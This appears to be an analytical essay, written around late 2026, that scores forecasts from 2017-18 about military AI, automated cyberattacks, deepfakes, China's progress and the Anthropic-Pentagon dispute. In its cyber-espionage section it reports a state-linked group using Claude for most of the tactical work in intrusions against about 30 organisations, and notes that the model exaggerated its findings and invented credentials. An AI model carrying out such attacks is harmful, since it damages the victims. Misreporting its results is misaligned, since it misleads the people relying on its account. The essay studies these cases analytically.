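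Horowitz and colleagues' forecast has held up in part. North Korea's law is consistent with it, but Perimeter is decades older than the forecast, and it is not clear how far China has automated its warning or planning. Boulanin and colleagues expected slow adoption, and that forecast has held up so far, though the public evidence is thin. They also thought AI would be most destabilising in regions where one nuclear power was much stronger than its rival, and might improve stability where forces were roughly equal. In 2020 India and Pakistan had the least developed public plans for AI of the states Boulanin and colleagues examined, so South Asia was not yet a good test of this idea.

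### Crises at machine speed

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an American fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of that within minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the market soon recovered most of its losses. As far as investigators could tell, none of the programs had malfunctioned.

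Two automated forces could interact in a similar way. If each side answers the other's last move with one 1.5 times as forceful, the twelfth reply will be about 130 times as forceful as the original move (1.5¹² ≈ 130).

| Time per reply | Time for 12 replies |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 second | 12 seconds |

If each reply is only 0.8 times as forceful as the last move, the replies die out however fast they come. Speed is dangerous when the replies are growing, because people have no time to notice and change the rule that generates them. War also has no institution that, like a stock exchange, can pause both sides. But missiles and aircraft need time to travel, so only forces that are already close together could fight at anything like this pace.

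RAND ran a wargame on this problem for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, described the scenario in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation, and the crisis became much more serious when people died. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. This is worrying because a side that signals resolve this way also gives up some of its ability to back down.

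The game covered a conventional conflict, and one game can show only that such escalation is conceivable, not how likely it is. The crisis games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, held in early 2023, allowed a better comparison because players were randomly assigned different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. The players all had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the differences in information had no observable effect on their strategy. This is mild evidence against the view that fear of a rival's AI will by itself destabilise a crisis, although the players did not face a real attack.

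There is no well-documented case of a crisis between nuclear powers that escalated because automated systems reacted to each other. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, but public accounts describe decisions by governments and commanders. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no live warhead, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. An automated system programmed to retaliate against any incoming missile might have fired.

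The absence of a flash war is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. The forecast applies only if both sides let machines respond with force without human approval, and no crisis between nuclear powers is known to have met that condition, so it cannot yet be judged. Even five such crises ending peacefully would prove little. If each had a 45 per cent chance of becoming a flash war, all five would still end without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Governments may also have avoided such automation because they took the warnings seriously. A near miss could also stay secret for years, as the Petrov incident did until the 1990s.

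## Automated cyberattack and forged media

Breaking into a well-defended network or faking a film of a president used to take skilled people. A program can attack another computer within seconds, and running another copy of it costs almost nothing. Several forecasters in 2017 and 2018 reasoned from that low cost that if software could do the skilled work, anyone who could pay for computing time could have it done.

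Allen and Chan applied this argument to both cyberattacks and forged media. Advanced intrusions, in which a team stays hidden in a network for months, were mostly the work of governments because experts were scarce. Allen and Chan expected capital to replace labour as the limit on such attacks. They thought defenders would have to let software act without approval because people couldn't respond fast enough to attacks at machine speed. They also imagined that cyberweapons would often kill people and that thieves would copy the AI tools of armies and spy agencies. They wrote that amateurs would soon be able to forge realistic video and that trust in evidence would suffer. Forged orders might confuse military command, and forgeries combined with hacking might threaten an economy or a government. Allen and Chan presented several of these claims as scenarios and gave no year for any of them.

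*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, 2018) covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which gives its forecasts a clearer deadline of February 2023. It forecast that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Greg Allen helped write both reports, so they are not independent.

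### How cheap labour widens the choice of victims

Brundage and colleagues based much of their argument on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or money. A message tailored to one person works better than a standard one but takes time to research and write, so attackers had to choose between sending standard messages to many people and tailored ones to a few.

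An attack pays on average only if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a tailored message takes $50 of an expert's time and works one time in ten. The attacker then needs victims worth more than $500 each. If a program can write an equally good message for 10 cents, a victim worth just over $1 is enough. This is why Brundage and colleagues expected more attackers, more attacks and less important targets.

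A later experiment supports the assumption that cheap, automated phishing messages can work as well as those written by people. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 12 per cent clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email, compared with 54 per cent for one written by human experts and 54 per cent for one that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The sample was small, and clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

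In 2018, cyberattacks using AI were still mostly theoretical. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and the program that won a 2016 Pentagon contest in automated hacking had done poorly against human experts. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. This figure can't be turned into a Brier score because it is a share of respondents rather than a probability. It is also hard to check whether those respondents were right, because victims often can't tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system carried out an attack.

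### The first largely automated campaign

The first well-documented case came in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. (Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, were among the 26 authors of 2018.)

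Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from investigating a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. Anthropic reports that in one stage Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 20 or 30 operations at once.

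The real saving was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company could see the group's activity in its own records, but it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account, and it sells the product whose abilities it was describing. Still, few companies would invent a report that spies had misused their product for weeks.

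The campaign is good evidence that software can replace much of the labour in an advanced intrusion, but weaker evidence that anyone with money can now run one, because this group was already well funded and professional. Anthropic noted that the group relied mainly on freely available tools and inferred that less experienced attackers could run similar campaigns.

### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the weaknesses they exploited were old, and the tools gave them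 no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

This matches the 2018 prediction that familiar attacks would become cheaper and more common much better than the prediction that AI would bring new kinds of attack. The rise also seems to have been recent. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase with the growing number of software flaws that AI was uncovering, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

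Japan has published the best numbers. Companies there must report a personal data leak within three to five days of discovering it, and the Personal Information Protection Commission has released monthly counts of leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
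| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The total of 2,094 in six and a half months compares with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The article adds that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the commission's figures do not separate those cases from the rest. The figures also overstate the number of attacks, because when hackers break into a cloud provider, the provider and each of its customers may file separate reports. A few such incidents could explain much of October's jump, but not the steady rise from May to September.

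On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running largely automated campaigns since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), says the targets included governments, police forces and other critical services around the world. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that a presidential order requires the term and that the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

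Agencies in three countries describe the same trend at about the same time, but none has published how many attacks used AI or how much damage they did. The forecast that AI would make attacks cheaper and more common has held up on capability but not on timing. There were early signs before the February 2023 deadline, such as a 2019 fraud in which criminals apparently imitated a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. But the first largely automated campaign on record came two and a half years after the deadline, and the sharp rise came a year after that.

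### Faster defence and copied tools

The FBI's advice supports Allen and Chan's claim about defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but still require a person to approve payments. This division is sensible because wrongly cutting off an employee's account causes about an hour of inconvenience, while a payment to a thief may never be recovered.

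Automatic defence can also do widespread damage. In one of Brundage and colleagues' scenarios, software companies stop a malware epidemic by sending out automatic countermeasures, which then disable millions of devices. In July 2024 something similar happened without any attack, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The claim that defenders would have to rely on autonomous systems has held up in part. Spam filters and antivirus programs were already acting without human approval in 2017, and the NCSC still thinks that ordinary precautions work against the new attacks, though it says many organisations do not take them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers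 of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Fixes protect only those who install them, a problem Brundage and colleagues foresaw when they expected large technology companies to protect their own users fairly well and small firms, poorer states and individuals to lag behind.

In May 2017, two months before Allen and Chan published their concerns about stolen tools, the WannaCry attack spread around the world using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The main tool in the 2026 warnings, ARTEX, was released openly by its developers in July for testing defences, so attackers did not have to steal it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, says the code disappeared from its main public site on 8 October. A search of internet records up to late November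 found 8,427 exposed control pages for the tool, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

Withdrawing the original did little to stop the tool from spreading, so Allen and Chan were right about copying. There is no public case of anyone stealing and passing on a military AI hacking system.

### Few deaths

The idea that cyberweapons would often kill is the furthest from what has happened. Some cyberattacks have contributed to deaths. In June 2024 criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said a delayed result was among the factors in a patient's death. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients between 2016 and 2021. But these deaths were a side effect of attacks made for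 money, and AI is not known to have played a part.

Killing with software alone is difficult because the attacker has to make some other machine do the harm, and dangerous machines usually have safety systems. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the plant shut itself down and nobody was hurt. Israel killed dozens of people in Lebanon with pagers and radios in September 2024, but it had hidden explosives inside the devices. Governments usually have more reliable ways to kill, and after breaking into an important network they often gain more by staying there unnoticed.

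The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, so deaths from cyberattacks could still become more common. Allen and Chan gave no date for their forecast, so it can't yet be called wrong, but nothing in the nine years since they published it supports the word "often".

### From a clumsy president to convincing crowds

In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing their report, amateurs on Reddit began posting "deepfakes", mostly pornographic videos with another person's face added. Making one with the early tools took many pictures of that person and a lot of patience.

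The first prominent military example came from the war in Ukraine. On 16 March 2022 hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body properly and the voice was too deep. The Ukrainian government had warned of such a forgery two weeks earlier, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the forgery.

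Forgeries had become more convincing by the time India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. In one, a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It drew about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news organisations repeated the claim. Older tricks spread just as well, such as passing off footage of Gaza or clips from a video game as scenes from the fighting.

In the Iran war of 2026, people could make a false battle scene with little more than a written description. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in about two weeks, including invented explosions and crowds. The forecast that amateurs would "soon" make realistic video has held up, though "soon" is too vague to score. Brundage and colleagues' five-year period was too short for this kind of video. In early 2023 an amateur could swap a face or copy a voice, but tools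 that produced a whole realistic scene with sound became widely available only in 2025.

People are bad at spotting forged media. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found that people told real from fake correctly about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of those studies used fakes that are now old.

### Belief and doubt

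Soubhik Barari and colleagues showed Americans an invented scandal about a politician as video, audio or text. The fake video convinced about 42 per cent of its viewers, roughly the same share as the audio and text versions. Video therefore seems no more deceptive than the other two, and false text already cost almost nothing to produce before deepfakes.

Forged media may do more harm by weakening trust than by deceiving people. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. Only about one in six believed it, but a third were unsure, and those who were unsure were less inclined to trust news on social media.

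Some of that doubt is reasonable. Let p be the chance that an event happened before anyone saw a video of it, r the chance that a real event would produce such a video, and f the chance that somebody would forge one if it had not happened. After seeing the video, the chance that the event happened is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If p is 20 per cent and r is 50 per cent, the video raises the chance to 93 per cent when forging is hard (f is 1 per cent), but only to 29 per cent when it is easy (f is 30 per cent). Easy forging therefore makes even a real video much weaker evidence. Viewers can partly make up for this by checking who filmed it and whether other cameras recorded the same thing, but they seldom have time to do so during a battle.

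Brundage and colleagues also expected that guilty people would find it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal "misinformation" won back some support when the evidence was text, but little when it was video. The experiments ended in 2022, before realistic generated video was common, so the result may no longer hold.

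People have doubted real footage in several crises. John Twomey and colleagues studied Twitter posts about deepfakes from the first half of 2022 and found people dismissing genuine footage from Ukraine. In March 2026, rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead and that Israel was hiding it with AI video. He replied with a video from a café in which he showed his hands, because people had claimed to see a sixth finger in an earlier video. The forecast that trust would erode has held up in part. People reject real evidence more readily, but video still persuades most viewers, and distrust of the news has many other causes.

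### Forged orders and shaken governments

Forged instructions can be very effective against a company. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were faked colleagues. In 2025, somebody used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempt had failed.

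No publicly known AI forgery has caused troops to move. The Zelensky video came closest, but it reached soldiers as a public broadcast, whereas real orders normally come from a known superior over a military channel, often with a code. A forger therefore needs access to that channel as well as a good likeness. Units that rely on ordinary phones and messaging apps, as many in Ukraine have, are more exposed. It is too early to judge Allen and Chan's claim, and the lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence against it because armies have good reason to hide a successful deception.

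The best example supporting the fear that forgeries could destabilize a government comes from Gabon, though the video was probably real. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for weeks after a stroke when his government released a video of his New Year's address at the end of 2018. He looked strange in it, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers who said the speech had increased their doubts about his fitness attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Later forensic tests found no sign of forgery. Bongo's long absence had worried people before the video appeared, so it is hard to say how much the suspicion of fakery contributed to the coup attempt.

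In May 2023, American share prices fell by about 0.3 per cent after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, circulated online. They recovered within minutes. Ten years earlier, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence about explosions at the White House, and prices fell by about 1 per cent before recovering. The sentence did more harm than the picture because it came from a source that traders trusted.

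### Capability against consequence

| Claim | Capability | Timing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced intrusions limited by capital instead of labour | Held up in part | No date | Held up in part |
| Cheaper attacks by more people, within five years | Held up | Failed | Held up in part |
| Defenders forced into machine-speed autonomy | Held up | No date | Held up in part |
| Stolen military AI tools spread | Held up in part | No date | Not yet due |
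| Cyberweapons often kill | Held up in part | No date | Not yet due |
| Amateurs make realistic video | Held up | Too vague to score | No claim |
| Trust in recorded evidence erodes | Held up | Held up in part | Held up in part |
| Forged orders confuse military command | Held up | No date | Not yet due |
| Forgeries threaten an economy or government | Held up | No date | Not yet due |

The forecasts of capability did better, although the table exaggerates the difference, since none of the undated forecasts of disaster could have failed yet.

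A forecaster who correctly predicts a tool can easily be wrong about the disaster it would cause, partly because a disaster requires several things to happen. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a tool will exist, a 60 per cent chance that somebody will then use it for a given purpose, a 50 per cent chance that it will get past the defences and a 30 per cent chance that the damage will then be severe. The chance of all four is about 8 per cent (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3).

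Attackers' motives explain which consequences arrived first. Theft of data and money grew because attackers profit from every success and can ignore their failures. Few people would profit from killing someone through a cyberattack on a power station, and those who want to cause deaths there can often use a bomb. A criminal who fails with one company can try another, but a forger who wants to confuse an army has to succeed at a particular moment against people who expect to be deceived.

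The argument from easy copying also left out limits that copying does not remove. An attacker can run a thousand copies of a hacking program, but only one person at a time can control the Associated Press's account, and a forged message from a general still has to get onto the army's radio network. Brundage and colleagues came close to this point when they predicted that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. Arup's loss supports their prediction, because the thieves got the money through an employee who was authorized to make the transfers, without having to break into the company's bank account.

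## Which countries would lead, and how fast armies would adopt AI

Companies and open projects, not government laboratories, made most of the tools used in the cyberattacks of 2026. Forecasters in 2017 and 2018 expected private firms to lead in AI generally, but they disagreed about which countries would benefit.

Allen and Chan expected private firms to hold most of the technology and to have tense relations with governments. They also expected small, advanced countries to gain power out of proportion to their population, because machines could do work that used to take many soldiers. Horowitz argued that the first army to use a technology built for ordinary customers may not stay ahead for long, because that technology is on sale almost everywhere. Few countries can copy a technology built only for armies, such as a stealth bomber. Horowitz added that reorganising an army to use the technology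 well is harder than buying it.

In the summary of her 2017 CNAS report, Kania wrote that China "may possess the potential to equal or surpass the United States" in AI, and that American forces should treat China's military as a true peer. O'Hanlon thought China or Russia might soon lead in military innovation. None of these claims had a date, but China's government had set itself three deadlines.

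### China's deadlines

The plan of July 2017 set goals for Chinese technology and for the yearly size of the country's core AI industry.

| Deadline | Goal for technology | Goal for core industry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Held up in part |
| 2025 | Major advances in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Held up in part |
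| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Not yet due |

In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best at recognising faces, but none had a language model to match OpenAI's GPT-3. By 2025 they led the world in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though a major advance in theory is harder to identify. Chinese officials put the size of the core AI industry at 578 billion yuan in 2023 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2025, which would meet the 2030 target five years early. Because officials also decide what counts as "core", the figure is weaker evidence of progress than the models.

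The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, about four months after OpenAI released its first model of that kind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a year later that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. American limits on chip exports are one likely reason for the gap.

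Seven months can be a large gap when models improve quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of the software tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time is four months, it can handle tasks only about 30 per cent as long. But most military uses don't need the newest model. A program that recognises trucks from a drone can be years old and still be useful, and an army that takes three years to introduce new software loses far more time than the seven months by which its country's laboratories trail.

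### What China's forces have fielded

There is good evidence that the Chinese military is buying AI, but much less that it can use AI in combat. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 2020 purchase records that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also described an armoured vehicle that the state arms company Norinco said could carry out support missions by itself. In the same report, a university team claimed that its DeepSeek-based program assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. The tenders show what the military wants to buy, and the claims about the vehicle and the program come from their developers.

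Chinese military writers have themselves been sceptical. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 59 of their articles in 2024 and found frequent complaints about poor data, weak networks and software that might not be trustworthy in battle. Kania had become more cautious by 2020, when she wrote in a paper for Brookings that nobody could assess with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons were, or whether its forces had fielded them. This is still largely true, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

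Kania's phrase "may possess the potential" is too vague to score. Her description of China as a peer has partly held up. China is close behind the United States in AI models and far ahead in making small drones, and both sides of the war in Ukraine depend on Chinese motors, batteries and cameras. But only the United States has shown it can run a large air campaign with AI in its targeting system.

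Russia has fallen behind in AI. In 2024 it ranked 31st of 83 countries in an index by the British company Tortoise Media, and its V2U attack drone relied on an American computer. But its forces have adapted quickly. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers, and Ukraine had to copy them. O'Hanlon's forecast has partly held up for Russia, though in drone warfare rather than AI. He did not foresee that Ukraine would lead at least as often.

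### Israel and Ukraine as tests

Israel, with about 10 million people, looks like the best case for the claim about small countries. Its army was the first known to use AI to propose targets on a large scale, and it has fought twice in two years against Iran, which has about nine times Israel's population. But Israel was already the strongest military power in its region in 1967. Its recent wars also depended on American bombs, about $3.8 billion a year in American military aid, and American crews who helped shoot down Iranian missiles. AI probably added to Israel's power, but nobody can say how much.

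Israel also shows how dependent a small country can be on foreign companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had used the company's cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A country that builds its own models can avoid this problem, but few small countries can afford to train one that competes with the best.

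Ukraine is a weaker test because it is not small. It had about 40 million people before the invasion, compared with Russia's 144 million, and it gets much of its money and weapons from abroad. Still, it has held off a much larger army for almost five years, largely with drones built from commercial parts. Its experience supports Horowitz's argument about diffusion better than it supports the claim about small countries. Russia could buy the same parts and soon caught up. Ukraine also relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

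An essay published by the Hoover Institution argued, more cautiously than Allen and Chan, that smaller states and armed groups might have an advantage in AI if they proved more agile and creative. Ukraine fits that description. Allen and Chan's claim has held up in part, since small and medium-sized countries have done more with AI than their populations would suggest, but mostly with support from a large ally.

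### From Google to Anthropic

Allen and Chan's forecast of tension between companies and governments came true within a year. In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

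Most of the industry later became more open to military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. By mid-2025, the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic was an unlikely company to have the next big dispute, because it had gone further into military work than its rivals. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

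The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

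Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

### Both sides' case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, without a supplier's veto. It also said the restrictions were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request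 for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to control them. He also wrote that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

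The two sides disagreed mainly about whether "lawful" was a strong enough limit. American policy permits autonomous weapons after a review, and the Pentagon can change that policy itself. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule out either of the uses that worried Anthropic, even if the Pentagon had no plans for them. The Pentagon replies that changing the law is a job for Congress, not a company. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the government punished Anthropic instead of buying from another company.

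### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
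| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for its criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

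The appeals court in Washington was more concerned with what Anthropic might do in future. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered permitted. Anthropic has no access to a model already in use, but it trains each new version and could train it to refuse. The Pentagon tests every version before using it, which should catch an obvious refusal but might miss a rare one. The same risk exists with other companies' models, but none of those companies had been labeled a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

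The Pentagon may for now keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, a government lawyer said the Pentagon meant to finish removing the company's products by 30 September. Judge Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors avoid all business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

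Both of Allen and Chan's claims about companies have held up. Private firms hold the technology, and their relations with the government have at times been worse than tense. But the dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a company without owning its technology. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business.

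### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

The Pentagon has also had trouble getting new technology from companies eager to sell it. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within two years. It was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

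By August 2025 Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), but Responsible Statecraft reports that the Congressional Research Service also put it in the hundreds. The service found unresolved technical problems and unclear costs as well. MeriTalk quotes officials who called this major progress because thousands more were on contract, but Replicator clearly missed its target, which was for systems delivered to soldiers rather than ordered.

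The programme may have delivered 900 systems, a number of drones that Ukraine's factories made about every two hours in 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of Ukraine's drones have a pilot and fly about 20 kilometres. A war over the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, would need larger and more expensive machines, though Hicks knew this when she set the target.

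Replicator's supporters argue that its real purpose was to teach the Pentagon to buy things faster. The programme has continued under a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which concentrates on larger attack drones, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’*. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small drones, and Hegseth promised tens of thousands of them in 2026 and hundreds of thousands in 2027. Those deliveries will test whether the Pentagon has learned to buy faster, and they will be better evidence than officials' statements about Replicator.

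### Why adoption is slow in some armies and fast in others

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) gives a general reason to expect disappointment. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, jokes that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". He argues that AI succeeds in business because business provides plenty of data, many chances to practise, and laws and institutions that keep conditions fairly stable. War, in his view, is rare, confusing and lawless, and the enemy is always trying to change the conditions.

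Lindsay also thinks most forecasters pay too much attention to machines that replace people and too little to everything else that has to change. Cars replaced horses only once there were roads, petrol stations and mechanics. Similarly, an army that adopts AI needs people to collect data, repair software and judge the AI's results, so automation can make the army more complicated instead of smaller. He expects AI to do best in the parts of military work that most resemble office work.

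His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software in 1985. He argued that programmers could not know in advance what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and that nobody could test the system realistically before it had to work. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Parnas recalled programmers flying to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

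American experience fits this argument in part. Maven spread quickly among staff officers, who do similar tasks every day on computers that are already connected. Replicator went much more slowly, but its delays are little evidence of whether AI can cope with the chaos of battle, because its drones never reached combat. The Pentagon usually begins planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. If an enemy learns to jam a new drone six months after engineers settle its design, an army that fields the drone in six weeks gets four and a half months of good use from it, while one that takes two years gets none. Procurement rules can therefore make adoption fail even if the software works.

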